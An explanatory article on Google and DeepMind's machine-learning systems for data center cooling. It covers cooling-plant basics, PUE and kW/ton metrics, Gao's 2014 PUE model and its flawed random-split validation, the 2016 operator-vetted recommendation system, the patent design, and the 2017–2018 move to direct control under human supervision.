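# Google DeepMind's machine-learning control of data center cooling and how it was validated

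## What does a data center's cooling plant do, and how is it normally controlled?

In July 2016 Google and DeepMind, the AI laboratory it had bought two years earlier, announced a machine-learning system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centers. Human operators checked the recommendations and applied them. In August 2018 they announced a successor that sent its settings directly to the plant under the operators' supervision. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) and *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) both featured energy savings prominently. But a cooling plant also has to keep servers from overheating on the hottest afternoon of the year and after a pump fails, and a lower electricity bill is weak evidence that it will. Here, validation means evidence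 that a controller does what is needed, safely, in the conditions it will meet.

### The path of the heat

Practically all the electricity a data center consumes becomes heat, so servers that draw 10 megawatts give off about 10 megawatts of heat. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues) describes how a large air-cooled site removes it. Server racks stand in rows between alternating cold and hot aisles. Air flows from the cold aisle through the servers into the hot aisle, which usually has a barrier around it to keep the two streams from mixing. Air handling units, of which a big floor has many dozens, draw in the hot air, pass it over coils full of cold water and blow it back into the cold aisle. Each unit has an adjustable fan, which sets the airflow, and an adjustable valve, which sets how much water runs through the coil. Operators watch the cold-aisle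 temperature and the difference in air pressure between the aisles, because the wrong pressure lets cool air bypass the servers.

Water leaves the server floor warm, and the cooling plant cools it again. Cooling towers do this outdoors by evaporation. The water temperature they can reach depends on the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth and reflects both air temperature and humidity. On a muggy day evaporation isn't enough, and a chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine, has to do some or all of the cooling. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical arrangement in which the chiller moves heat from the chilled-water loop, which serves the building, to a separate condenser-water loop, which runs to the towers. Pumps circulate the water in both loops.

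*Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization* (Gao, 2014) describes a Google cooling plant by the number and speed of the process water pumps and condenser water pumps running, the number of cooling towers, chillers and dry coolers in use, and the target temperatures for the water leaving the towers and for the pumps that inject chilled water. Dry coolers are closed-circuit radiators that replace the towers when ice is a risk, but they are less efficient. At the site Gao studied, the chillers came on only after the towers reached full capacity.

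These parts affect one another, and the effects are not proportional. A fan's power draw rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so two tower fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed for a quarter of the electricity. Spreading the load over more towers therefore saves energy, but spreading it over more chillers wastes energy, because a lightly loaded chiller runs inefficiently. Gao found that warmer water from the towers saved energy at a Google site, while a Google operator in the 2018 announcement credited the newer system with saving energy by making colder water than usual in winter. Both can be right, because the best setting changes with the weather and the load, and any control scheme for such a plant has to deal with that.

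### Local loops and supervisory rules

Conventional control splits the job into two layers. The lower one consists of fast local loops, each of which holds a single measurement at a setpoint, the target value for that piece of equipment. If air leaves a unit at 21°C and the setpoint is 20°C, the loop opens the water valve a little, measures again and corrects again. Most such loops use a formula called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. With e for the gap between setpoint and measurement, the correction is

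K₁ × e + K₂ × (e summed over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

and an engineer tunes the three constants for each machine. PID loops are cheap and well understood. They are also blind to everything except their own sensor. On the floor that Lazic and colleagues studied, every air handler had its own PID controller, and the units could settle into a state where some did little work while others ran flat out to compensate. A layer of supervisory software above them nudged the local controls back into balance.

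Supervisory control is the upper layer. It chooses the setpoints and decides which machines run, and the control loops below carry out those choices. In a chiller plant, it usually follows a list of rules called a Sequence of Operations. A simple rule might start a second chiller when the first has run close to full load for ten minutes. Engineers write the rules from experience and basic physics. Luo and colleagues explain that such rules rarely come near the best possible efficiency because there are too many combinations of setpoints, the best one depends on weather and load, and the plant changes as equipment ages. Evans and Gao add that each data center has its own layout, so rules tuned for one may not suit another.

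DeepMind's systems worked at the supervisory layer, where they first recommended settings and later issued instructions directly. According to Lazic and colleagues, the early work improved efficiency by changing two kinds of setpoint, the temperature of water leaving the cooling towers and that of the injected chilled water. In the 2018 version, the local control system still checked and carried out each instruction, and the old rules stayed installed as a fallback.

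Lazic and colleagues at Google built a controller that did the job of the PID loops, setting fan speeds and valve openings on the server floor every 30 seconds. The 2018 system worked at a different layer of control and took a new reading of the plant every five minutes. A good result at one layer is encouraging for the other, but does not show that the same approach will work there.

### Measuring efficiency

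Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the total energy a data center building uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that all the energy went to the computing equipment. If the servers use 10,000 kilowatt-hours in an hour and the whole building uses 11,200, the PUE is 1.12. That was Google's average across its fleet in 2013, down from 1.21 in 2008 by Gao's account. ASHRAE's *Integrated Design Principles*, guidance from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, gives about 1.4 to 1.6 for traditional designs and close to 1.10 for the best new liquid-cooled ones.

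Improvements in cooling change PUE only slightly because cooling is just part of the overhead. If cooling accounts for 700 of the 1,200 overhead kilowatt-hours in the example, cutting its energy use by 10 percent lowers PUE from 1.12 to 1.113. PUE can also fall without any improvement to the data center. If the servers get busier and use 12,000 kilowatt-hours while the overhead stays at 1,200, PUE drops to 1.10.

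The other measure, kW/ton, is narrower. It is the electrical power used per ton of cooling delivered, where a ton is a refrigeration unit equal to about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed. A plant that draws 500 kilowatts to remove 3,500 kilowatts of heat, or about 1,000 tons, runs at 0.5 kW/ton. If it drew 400 kilowatts instead, it would run at 0.4, an improvement of 20 percent. Mild weather also lowers the number, even when the controller has not improved. Google's 2016 system aimed to improve PUE, while the 2018 results were reported in kW/ton, which is one reason their headline percentages are not directly comparable.

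### Four terms from machine learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. For a cooling plant, the inputs are sensor readings and settings. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The last layer produces a prediction, such as the PUE. Training repeatedly compares the predictions with what the sensors recorded and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Gao explains that this approach is useful because nobody has to specify beforehand how the pumps, towers and weather interact. However, the predictions are less reliable in conditions that the training data hardly covers. Gao's model generally made larger errors when PUE rose above 1.14, where it had few training examples.

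An ensemble, a group of networks trained to make the same prediction, is a partial remedy. In the version Luo and colleagues used, the networks differ only in their random starting weights and the order in which they receive the data. Their predictions tend to agree where training examples are plentiful. If five networks predict a water temperature within a tenth of a degree of 18°C, there is some reason to rely on the prediction. If the predictions range from 16°C to 23°C, the controller can treat the proposed action as risky. Networks trained on the same records can still share the same mistake, so agreement doesn't guarantee that a prediction is right.

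Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a good policy, meaning a rule that picks an action for each situation, from the results of earlier actions. After each action the learner receives a reward, and it looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. For Luo and colleagues the situation was a set of sensor readings, the action a set of setpoints and on/off commands, and the reward the energy used in five minutes with a minus sign in front. The method made its name in games, where a bad move costs nothing. In a working plant a bad move can overheat equipment, so the learner also needs constraints.

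Model-predictive control uses a model of how the plant responds to plan the best series of actions over a short period ahead. The controller carries out only the first action, then measures the plant and plans again, which keeps errors in the model from accumulating. Luo and colleagues prefer reinforcement learning because, they say, model-predictive control requires a detailed physical model of every building. Traditional versions do, but Lazic and colleagues learned an adequate model from a few hours of cautious experimenting. They also call their work an application of reinforcement learning, so the distinction between the two methods is not sharp.

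### When the cooling stops

On 15 July 2026, the utility voltage dipped for three milliseconds at a third-party facility that Google uses in the Netherlands (Google Cloud, 2026). The chiller controller dropped offline and failed to signal the chilled-water pumps to restart. The chillers still had power, but they shut down because no water was flowing through them, and the redundant source was unavailable because of construction work. Within 41 minutes, alerts were coming in for network switches above 60°C. About two hours after the dip, the data hall reached 44°C, which is above the safe limit for the machines. Staff restarted the pumps by switching them from automatic to manual. Customers of three cloud services had interruptions over a span of 14 hours and 55 minutes, part of it due to a separate power failure in one row of racks. Google Cloud's account mentions no machine-learning controller.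 The failure was in ordinary automation, and better setpoints would not have helped.

People also make expensive mistakes with cooling. In November 2025, trading at CME Group, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, stopped for more than ten hours because a data center near Chicago overheated. The temperature inside passed 38°C in freezing weather (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*, 2025). The owner, CyrusOne, blamed staff and contractors who had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before the frost, and CME said the first attempts at repair made matters worse (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). A learned controller should be compared with human-run plants like this one, which sometimes fail.

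When cooling fails, how long operators have before the servers overheat depends on how densely the servers are packed and how much cooling remains. In *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, Lin, Zhang and VanGilder simulated a small room with 400 kilowatts of servers and no cooling. The average air temperature rose from 28°C to almost 35°C in the first minute, and the whole room was unacceptably hot after about five minutes. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research bids due in December 2025, gives a similar range for air-cooled sites, with at least one minute, and often several, before servers have to slow down to avoid overheating.

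Liquid-cooled servers slow down much sooner after a cooling failure than air-cooled ones. Direct-to-chip cooling, now standard for dense AI racks, runs coolant through plates mounted on the processors. ASHRAE cites measurements of around 30 seconds from loss of flow to slowdown at full load, on servers less powerful than today's. Most data centers are still air-cooled.

Given these times, a plant has to rely on local controls, backup power and people on site to handle a sudden failure, because a controller that takes a reading every five minutes is too slow. The supervisory layer still affects how much time they have. Lin and colleagues point out that warmer temperature setpoints and less spare cooling capacity save energy in normal running but leave operators less time to react when the cooling fails.

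## How did the 2016 recommendation system work?

The recommendation system grew out of a side project by Jim Gao, a mechanical engineer on Google's data center team. Joe Kava, then Google's vice president for data centers, described the project in a 2014 blog post, *Better data centers through machine learning*. Gao studied machine learning during work time Google set aside for employees' own ideas, and used sensor records the company already kept to predict PUE. Gao published the method in a white paper in May 2014. DeepMind's researchers joined in 2016 and changed the design substantially, but the white paper has details about data and testing that the later announcements lack.

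### Predicting PUE from 19 inputs

Gao's model was a single neural network with 19 inputs. Two measured the electrical load of the servers and the campus networking room. Eleven described the cooling plant, including pump speeds, water temperature setpoints and the temperature gap across the heat exchangers. The remaining six were weather readings, such as wind speed and direction. Gao left out the cold-aisle temperature because it results from the other settings.

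The data consisted of 184,435 readings at five-minute intervals, or about two years of operation. Each one paired the 19 inputs with the PUE of the same moment, so the network estimated the PUE that goes with a set of conditions and did not forecast ahead. It had five hidden layers of 50 units each, which comes to about 11,000 adjustable weights. Training looked for the weights that minimized

J = (1/2m) × Σ(predicted PUE − actual PUE)² + λ × Σ(weight)²

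where m is the number of training examples. The second term penalizes large weights, which often mean that a network is fitting noise, and Gao set λ to 0.001.

On the test data, the network's mean absolute error was 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Kava called the models "99.6 percent accurate", which matches an error of about 0.4 percent of a PUE of 1.1. This figure is generous because PUE can't fall below 1, so only the overhead above 1 is worth predicting. At a PUE of 1.10, an error of 0.004 is 4 percent of the overhead. If a site's PUE stayed between 1.08 and 1.14, someone who guessed 1.10 every time would never be off by more than 4 percent and could claim at least 96 percent accuracy. Gao did not compare the network with a simple method like this.

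### What Google did with the model

The model also helped staff catch faults. Google had begun counting natural gas in its PUE figures in 2011, and the new gas meters reported in different units. Local staff noticed the problem because the recorded PUE exceeded the model's prediction by 0.02 to 0.1 whenever the site burned gas.

The model also helped with planning. An electrical upgrade at one site required moving about 40 percent of the server traffic elsewhere for several days. Staff tested cooling configurations in the model and used the results, along with their own judgment, to choose one that lowered PUE by about 0.02 compared with the previous configuration. It is not possible to say how much of that reduction was due to the model.

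To see how each input affected PUE, Gao changed one at a time in the model and held the other 18 constant. The heat content of the outdoor air had the largest effect, followed closely by the server load. Some of the resulting curves describe weather that cannot occur, because humidity, heat content and the two air temperatures depend on one another. The network therefore had no training data in which only one of them changed.

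One curve showed PUE falling by about 0.005 if the water from the cooling towers was 3°F (1.7°C) warmer. To test this, staff raised the setpoints for the towers and the chilled-water injection pumps so that the water reaching the server floor was 3°F warmer. Gao compared three weeks at the higher temperature with a year and a half at the old one, using only periods with similar server load and wet-bulb temperature. When the towers were cooling alone, the average PUE was about 0.005 lower, as predicted. There was no such reduction when the chillers were also running, because at this site they start only once the towers are at full capacity. For 10 megawatts of servers, a reduction of 0.005 saves 50 kilowatts.

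This test is the best evidence in the white paper because people changed a setting and measured what happened. It still compares one short period with a long earlier one. Filtering by load and wet-bulb temperature would not correct for a freshly cleaned heat exchanger or a recalibrated sensor. Three weeks of readings are enough to average out random errors in PUE, but not a lasting shift from a change like these. Gao gave no margin of error. He wrote that Google had confirmed the other curves too, but for most of them he did not give the measurements.

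By November 2014 Google had used the model at several sites. *Google's Focus on Performance improves Data Center PUE 8 - 25%*, a blog post about a conference talk by Kava and Gao, reported savings of 8 to 25 percent of cooling energy, with an average of 15 percent, but did not explain how Google had measured them. The model only provided information to the engineers and did not control the equipment. Gao told the audience that Google started with the site that had the cleanest data. That choice was sensible, but it makes the first site a poor guide to the others.

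### Why the error figure flatters the model

Gao shuffled the readings into random order, then used 70 percent to train the network and the other 30 percent for cross-validation and testing. The readings were five minutes apart, and conditions in a cooling plant change very little in that time, so consecutive readings are nearly identical. With a random 70/30 split, a test reading has a 91 percent chance (1 − 0.3²) of having at least one of its two immediate neighbors in the training set, and a more than 99 percent chance of having a training reading within ten minutes. The test therefore mostly measured how well the network filled small gaps in its training data, whereas operators need to know how well it would predict next month's readings.

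*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) shows how misleading random splits can be. The study trained six kinds of model on readings taken every second aboard a Canadian Coast Guard ship. With random splits, every model did about as well on the test data as on the training data, and ten reshuffles gave the same result. When the models were trained on the earliest 80 percent of the record and tested on the last 20 percent, the gap between training and test scores widened sharply for those that combine many decision trees. Gao's network was a different type of model and its readings were further apart, so the size of the effect in his case is unknown, and only a test on separate periods could have measured it.

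Gao shuffled the data to avoid training on older examples and testing on newer ones. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) instead recommends holding out the final period, ideally a full year, or keeping whole days or weeks together on one side of the split. With two years of data or less, holding out a full year would have left the network short of training examples, but holding out whole weeks spread across the seasons would have been practical.

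Testing on a random split of the data is still common. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports an average PUE error of 0.00225 for the Frontier supercomputer on a random 80/20 split, and *A Bidirectional Gated Recurrent Unit Model for PUE Prediction in Data Centers* (2025) cites Gao's error of 0.004 as a reference point. Comparing these errors across sites is not very informative unless the test designs match.

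Separately, readings were scarce above a PUE of 1.14, and errors grew there. PUE tends to be high in hot weather or when a site is lightly used, and a cooling plant has the least spare capacity in hot weather. An average over all readings hides poor accuracy in these conditions because so few readings come from them.

Even a model that predicted PUE perfectly on separate weeks could be wrong about what would happen if operators departed from the existing rules. Suppose a site always starts its second chiller when the wet-bulb temperature passes a certain point. In the records, the second chiller and muggy weather occur together, so a network can predict PUE accurately from the weather alone without learning how the chiller affects it. That network would have no sound basis for recommending that operators switch the chiller off.

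Luo and colleagues found that models trained on data from commercial buildings run by fixed rules had low errors, but their predictions often did not change when the proposed settings changed. The team added a few dozen checks based on engineering knowledge, such as whether predicted energy use moved in the right direction when a chiller switched off. They also found that the models could learn some effects only after they discarded the rule-based data, even though they had about ten times as much of it as data from their own controller. Similarly, Lazic and colleagues got a better controller for a Google server floor from three hours of deliberate experiments than from a week of ordinary records.

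Gao's water temperature test resolves this concern for one setting at one site. In his section on limitations, he warns that different sets of weights can fit the same data equally well, and he leaves the analyst and the operator to judge the predictions. Two such networks could have the same error but produce opposite recommendations for a setting that had rarely changed.

### The three ensembles of 2016

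The system that Evans and Gao announced in July 2016 predicted the average future PUE, which the white paper's model did not. The change matters because a setting can lower power use for a few minutes but raise it later, for instance by letting the water warm up until a chiller has to start. The new system also used an ensemble of neural networks instead of a single one.

Two further ensembles predicted how each recommended action would affect the temperature and pressure in the data center over the next hour, so that the system could reject actions that would exceed the plant's operating limits. Minimizing PUE alone would lead to turning equipment down, since cooling less always uses less energy in the short run. Operators then vetted the remaining recommendations and applied them by hand, as Gamble and Gao confirmed two years later.

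The announcement gave no network sizes, prediction errors or temperature limits, though Evans and Gao promised a publication explaining the method. Neither post gives the number of recommendations that operators rejected, which would help in judging the system's safety. If operators regularly caught bad advice, the 2016 system's good record was partly due to them, and a version without them would need another way to catch it.

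### What the patent adds

Evans, Gao and colleagues described the design more fully in a patent application, *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (2018), which they had filed in January 2017, six months after the announcement.

1. The system reads the state of the plant from its sensors, including temperatures, power draw, pump speeds and which machines are on. It can also take in weather forecasts.
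2. It lists the possible combinations of settings, which the patent calls slates. One example has the tower setpoint at 68 degrees, a bypass valve at 27 degrees, a pump at 500 revolutions per minute and ten cooling units running. Continuous settings become steps, so a valve that can be anywhere from 0 to 1 gets the values 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on.
3. Constraint models predict the temperature and pressure over the next hour for each slate, and the system throws out every slate that would break a limit.
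4. An ensemble of perhaps ten models predicts the future PUE for each remaining slate.
5. The system ranks the slates and passes the best one to an operator, or directly to the control system.

Listing every combination of settings soon takes a lot of computation. A valve that moves from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 has 21 positions, and five settings with 21 values each make about 4.1 million combinations.

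The patent also shows how disagreement within the ensemble can affect the choice. Each model trains on its own random sample of the historical data, drawn so that some readings appear more than once and others are missing. For each slate the system takes the mean of the predicted PUEs and their standard deviation, a measure of how far apart they are. Its cautious mode ranks slates by

mean + k × standard deviation

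where k is a fixed number and the lowest score wins. Suppose slate A has a mean of 1.100 and a standard deviation of 0.002, while slate B has a mean of 1.098 and a standard deviation of 0.010. With k = 1, A scores 1.102 and B scores 1.108, so the system picks A, although B's average looks better. The exploring mode subtracts the second term. A then scores 1.098 and B 1.088, and the system picks B to find out what it does. The results go back into training. Exploration is a direct remedy for the shortage of data about unusual settings, at the price of trying uncertain ones in a working plant.

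The system explicitly penalizes uncertainty in its PUE predictions. For the temperature and pressure predictions, the patent describes only combining the models' outputs into a final score, with no extra margin required when their outputs differ. The margin matters more for safety in these predictions, because a wrong temperature prediction can overheat servers, while a wrong PUE prediction wastes some electricity.

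The patent application does not prove what Google ran in 2016. Patent applicants describe as many variants as they can, and this application allows for a single model or an ensemble, for advice or automatic control, and for targets such as water use or the electricity bill. The temperature and pressure models with their one-hour horizon also appear in the announcement, so they are well supported. The ten models, the valve steps and the suggested hourly rhythm for recommendations are only examples. Even the order of the steps is uncertain, because the announcement describes the temperature and pressure models as a check on actions that the PUE model had already recommended. In the version granted in May 2020, Evans and colleagues narrowed the main claim to methods that screen out slates with constraint models before ranking them, but that change defines what DeepMind owns and is not evidence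 of the equipment at any site.

Accounts also differ on whether the system used reinforcement learning. TWIML AI's *Google Uses Machine Learning to Cut Datacenter Power Usage*, citing a Bloomberg report, said that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had hinted at a technique like the one behind the company's Atari-playing software. The patent describes models trained by supervised learning, which means fitting them to recorded outcomes, and briefly mentions a reinforcement learning loop. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count Google's data center cooling as reinforcement learning without a public primary source. That seems right for the 2016 system, since everything in the announcement amounts to prediction followed by a choice among options. The case for reinforcement learning is stronger for the 2018 controller, because Luo and colleagues, many of them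 at DeepMind and Google, describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to it.

### A lesson for the operators: spread the load

Operators told Gamble and Gao that they had learned some new practices from the recommendation system. The one example in the post is spreading the cooling load across more equipment, which goes against a natural instinct to switch off whatever is not needed.

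Cooling tower fans show why spreading the load over more equipment can save power. A fan's power draw varies with the cube of its speed, so a fan at half speed draws one eighth of its full power. Two fans at half speed therefore move as much air as one at full speed, using a quarter of the power. Energy Star, the US government's efficiency program, gives the same figure for the cooling units inside a data center. In *Variable Flow Over Cooling Towers*, the cooling tower manufacturer SPX Cooling gives an example in which four fans at half speed draw 20 horsepower in total, compared with 80 for two at full speed. The company adds that the saving depends on distributing the water properly across all the towers in use.

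Each additional tower saves less power than the one before. If n identical fans share the work of one, total power falls to 1/n² of the original, so a second fan saves 75 percent and a third saves only another 14 percent of the original power. The cube law is also an idealization. Jadhav and Liu (2026) note in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* that the exponent for real pumps can differ from 3, and they repeated their calculations with 2.5 and 2. With those exponents, running two fans at half speed would save about 65 or 50 percent instead of 75.

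For other equipment the advice can be wrong. Gao's 2014 curves show PUE falling as more cooling towers run, but rising with each extra dry cooler or pump running at a fixed speed. Whether running another chiller saves energy depends on the load. In one of the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons and less than one at 800 tons, in similar weather.

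The 2018 post does not specify which equipment the operators meant or how much energy the change saved. If they meant the cooling towers, Google had made the same point in its white paper two years before the recommendation system was introduced. Operators could check the advice against the fan laws before following it. Once they understood it, they could add it to the ordinary control rules, where it would continue to save energy with the neural networks switched off.

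## How did Google move from recommendations to direct control?

Google published the dates of its announcements but not when its plants changed over. The best clue to when direct control began, the most important change, is the axis of a graph.

| Date | Stage | Who changed the settings | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | A model predicts PUE from past records | Engineers, with the model as one source of information | Several sites by November 2014 |
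| July 2016 | Software recommends settings | Operators, after vetting the recommendations | Tests at one live data center, more sites planned |
| Around autumn 2017 (inferred) | Direct control within narrow limits | The controller, through the local control system | Unknown |
| 17 August 2018 | Google announces direct control | The controller, through the local control system | "Multiple" data centers, more planned |
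| No date | Wider limits | The controller, through the local control system | A stated plan |

In 2014 direct control was still a long way off. That May, 1sockchuck wrote in *Data Center With a Brain*, a summary for the technology site Slashdot, that Google's data centers "aren't yet ready to drive themselves."

Gamble and Gao do not give a launch date for direct control. Their performance graph runs from September 2017 to July 2018, and they describe the 12 percent improvement at its start as the initial launch. They also write that the rise to about 30 percent took nine months, which would place the launch at the end of October 2017 if counted back from the end of July 2018. A launch in September or October 2017 fits both statements. The date remains uncertain because the graph plots a trailing twelve-month figure, so its first points may include earlier trials or months when operators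 still applied the settings by hand.

If that date is right, the controller had been running for ten or eleven months when Google announced it. The trade publication Data Center Knowledge reported the story about two weeks before the announcement, and Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* reprinted the opening of its article. During a tornado watch, the system at a Midwestern site changed the cooling plant's settings in a way that the operators found counterintuitive. After looking more closely, they concluded that the change saved energy in those conditions. Under the 2016 arrangement, they would have examined the change before it was made rather than afterwards. The reprinted passage covers only energy use, not how much spare cooling the new settings left in case the storm hit the site.

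### Why Google removed the manual step

According to Gamble and Gao, the idea came from the operators, who found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether they could get similar savings without the manual work.

At the hourly pace suggested in DeepMind's patent application, someone has to check and enter 24 sets of settings a day. The 2018 controller works every five minutes, which makes 288 sets a day, or about 105,000 a year at each site. No operator could vet all of those by hand, so running at that pace depended on removing the manual step. Peter Pellerzi, a senior Google engineer, made a similar point in 2025 on a Google podcast, *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*, saying that anyone who had to adjust the knobs on a control panel every two minutes would lose their mind.

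The heavy workload explains why Google wanted automation, but it doesn't show whether the software was ready. The public evidence on readiness is mostly a remark by Joe Kava. He told MIT Technology Review, in *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI*, that managers trusted the earlier system and had few concerns about delegating more control to an AI.

Google's staff were less confident at first. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman told an energy conference in 2016 that the company's engineers had been "very cynical" about whether DeepMind could cut cooling energy by 40 percent, The Energyst reported. Two years of working with the recommendations could well have changed their minds. Amanda Gasparik, a Google data center engineer, shared the byline on the 2018 announcement on Google's blog, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik,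 Gamble and Gao, 2018).

Still, Kava was the executive responsible for the data centers and was speaking at a launch. Kava was also describing trust in a system whose advice managers could reject.

### Did the 2016 system already control the plant?

Press coverage in July 2016 gave the impression that Google had already moved to direct control. On 19 July Bloomberg published an interview with DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, which also ran in Data Center Knowledge as *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI* (2016). Bloomberg reported that Google had in recent months put a DeepMind system "in control of parts of its data centers." Hassabis said that it "controls about 120 variables," including fans, cooling systems and windows. Business Insider's *Google is using DeepMind's AI to slash its enormous electricity bill* also used the word "control," and InfoQ's *DeepMind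 AI Program Increases Google Data Center Cooling Power Usage Efficiency* (2016) said the software was in charge of managing a data center's control systems.

The journalists' mistake was somewhat understandable, because the graph of a typical test day in Evans and Gao's announcement has the labels "ML Control On" and "ML Control Off". But the sentence introducing the graph refers to turning the machine learning *recommendations* on and off. Suleyman likewise spoke of "suggested actions" in the 2016 talk. Two years later, Gamble and Gao wrote that operators had vetted and implemented the actions, and MIT Technology Review reported that managers had decided whether to follow the advice.

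The later version is more credible. Gao worked on the project from the beginning and signed both announcements, and the 2018 text is specific about who did what. The Hassabis interview is imprecise. Bloomberg's article describes the system as manipulating computer servers as well as cooling equipment, while Evans and Gao describe only cooling. The figure of 120 may not refer to controls. Suleyman said that DeepMind had started with about 1,200 variables describing the plant's condition and condensed them into around 120 "state representations". If Hassabis meant the same 120, they were mostly inputs to the software, and it could influence a smaller number of settings.

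The 2018 account also calls for caution. Google was presenting direct control as the first of its kind, which gave it a motive to draw a sharp line between the two systems. DeepMind's patent application allowed for automatic control as well as advice. Engineers may have let the software write settings directly for a day of testing, while operators still made the changes in everyday use. Neither announcement mentions such a trial, but it would explain the label on the graph.

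Who entered the settings during the test affects how to read its results. If operators entered every setting, the graph shows the combined performance of the software and the operators. If the software entered them, Google had tried direct control more than a year before its apparent launch, and the 2017 controller had a longer history of testing than the 2018 announcement suggests.

### What a period of advice can test

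It is sensible to have a system only make recommendations at first, because engineers can check whether the sensor data are good enough and whether the predictions hold for the settings that operators accept, while operators learn how the software behaves. An operator who rejects a recommendation usually has a reason, and engineers can turn that reason into a written limit. Operators defined the safety constraints for the 2018 controller, although Gamble and Gao don't say whether any of them came from rejected recommendations.

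But a good record with operators screening the recommendations doesn't show that the software would be safe acting on its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one recommendation in 1,000 would cause trouble and operators catch 95 percent of the bad ones. A site that gets hourly recommendations would receive 8,760 a year, about nine of them bad, and its operators would miss roughly one bad recommendation every two years. If the errors are independent, the site would have about a 40 percent chance of a spotless record after two years, which would look like good evidence for the software.

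Without operators to filter its recommendations, the same software would cause trouble nine times a year. If it made a decision every five minutes, the figure could reach 105, though consecutive decisions resemble each other, so there would be fewer separate incidents. Automatic checks can do much of the operators' filtering, and Google built several into the controller. The clean record from the advisory period would not show how well these checks replace operators unless Google had also run them on the recommendations that operators rejected.

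The records also lack results for recommendations that operators rejected, because those were never tried on the plant. They cover only the proposals that an experienced person thought reasonable, which are the least likely to go wrong.

A controller that acts every five minutes also takes readings that its own recent actions are still changing. If water temperature takes 20 minutes to respond fully to a new setpoint, the controller may make three more changes before it sees the full result of the first, and it can overshoot and then overcorrect. An operator who enters a new setting once an hour would never cause this problem, so months of recommendations would not reveal it.

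Direct control also meant that a new setting would take effect unless someone noticed a problem and stepped in, whereas a recommendation changed nothing if the operator was too busy or unsure to act on it. A manager watching the 2018 system at work could see how confident it was in each proposed change and intervene, according to MIT Technology Review.

Google reduced these risks by starting direct control within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this gave up some energy savings for safety and reliability. They planned to expand the range as the technology matured. Each expansion exposes the controller to conditions in which it has not acted before, so a good record within the old limits is only partial evidence that it will perform well within the new ones.

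### What Google has not disclosed about the handover

In August 2018, the engineering magazine *Electronics Cooling* remarked that much of Google's data from the two years between the announcements was unpublished (*DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling*, 2018). The missing figures include the share of recommendations that operators accepted. If operators checked carefully and still accepted 99 percent, removing them would have changed little. But busy operators who approved everything would produce a similarly high share, so the reasons for any refusals matter too.

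Silent running would have been an obvious step between advice and control, and Google may well have taken it, though neither announcement mentions it. In such a trial, the new controller reads live data and calculates every five minutes what it would do, but its commands aren't carried out and the old rules keep running the plant. Engineers can then count how often the controller proposes something outside the limits, loses its connection or reverses its decisions from one step to the next. Silent running can't show how the plant would have responded, but it tests the software at full speed without an operator's filtering and without risk to the servers.

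The criteria for moving on are also unknown. Google could have required a certain number of weeks without a serious error, a successful summer or a set of simulated failures, or it could have relied on the judgment of the managers whose trust Kava described. The public material does not show who could approve the change or what would have led them to refuse. It is unclear whether every new site had its own advisory period or started with direct control because it had worked elsewhere. The differences between data centers are a good reason to repeat the early stages at each one.

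### How widely does Google use the controller now?

In 2018 Gao told the sustainability publication Trellis that the system was "currently live in multiple Google data centers with plans to roll out further" (Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*). MIT Technology Review also referred to several sites, but neither publication gave a number. Suleyman talked in 2016 about offering the technology as a service to other data center operators, but Gao said two years later that Google was focusing first on refining it internally and bringing it to more of its own sites.

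Pellerzi's podcast interview from early 2025 is the best recent evidence that Google still uses machine learning for cooling. Pellerzi said that Google had been using machine learning to run its cooling plants for several years, and described watching the software turn down a chiller and raise fan and pump speeds based on the weather expected two hours later. That sounds like direct control, but Pellerzi works on data center construction and said that cooling software was not their field. The interview does not cover how many sites have the system or whether Google ever widened the system's limits.

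According to the trade publication Data Centre Magazine (2026), the system "now makes recommendations that human operators review and implement," with more automation planned. This matches how the system worked in 2016 but contradicts the 2018 announcement and Pellerzi's description. The magazine probably repeated old information. Google could have gone back to recommendations at some sites, but there is no other sign of it.

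Google's recent publications contain little about learned control of cooling. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), written by five Google executives in April 2026, describes the company's uses of AI to cut emissions, from timing traffic lights to rerouting aircraft. Its sections on data center efficiency and cooling omit learned control, which would have been an obvious example. The online highlights of Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) and the company's sustainability page on its operations, *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, also leave it out. These omissions are weak evidence that Google has stopped using the controller, because companies rarely advertise eight-year-old software, and AI hardware and clean energy purchases now dominate this kind of publication.

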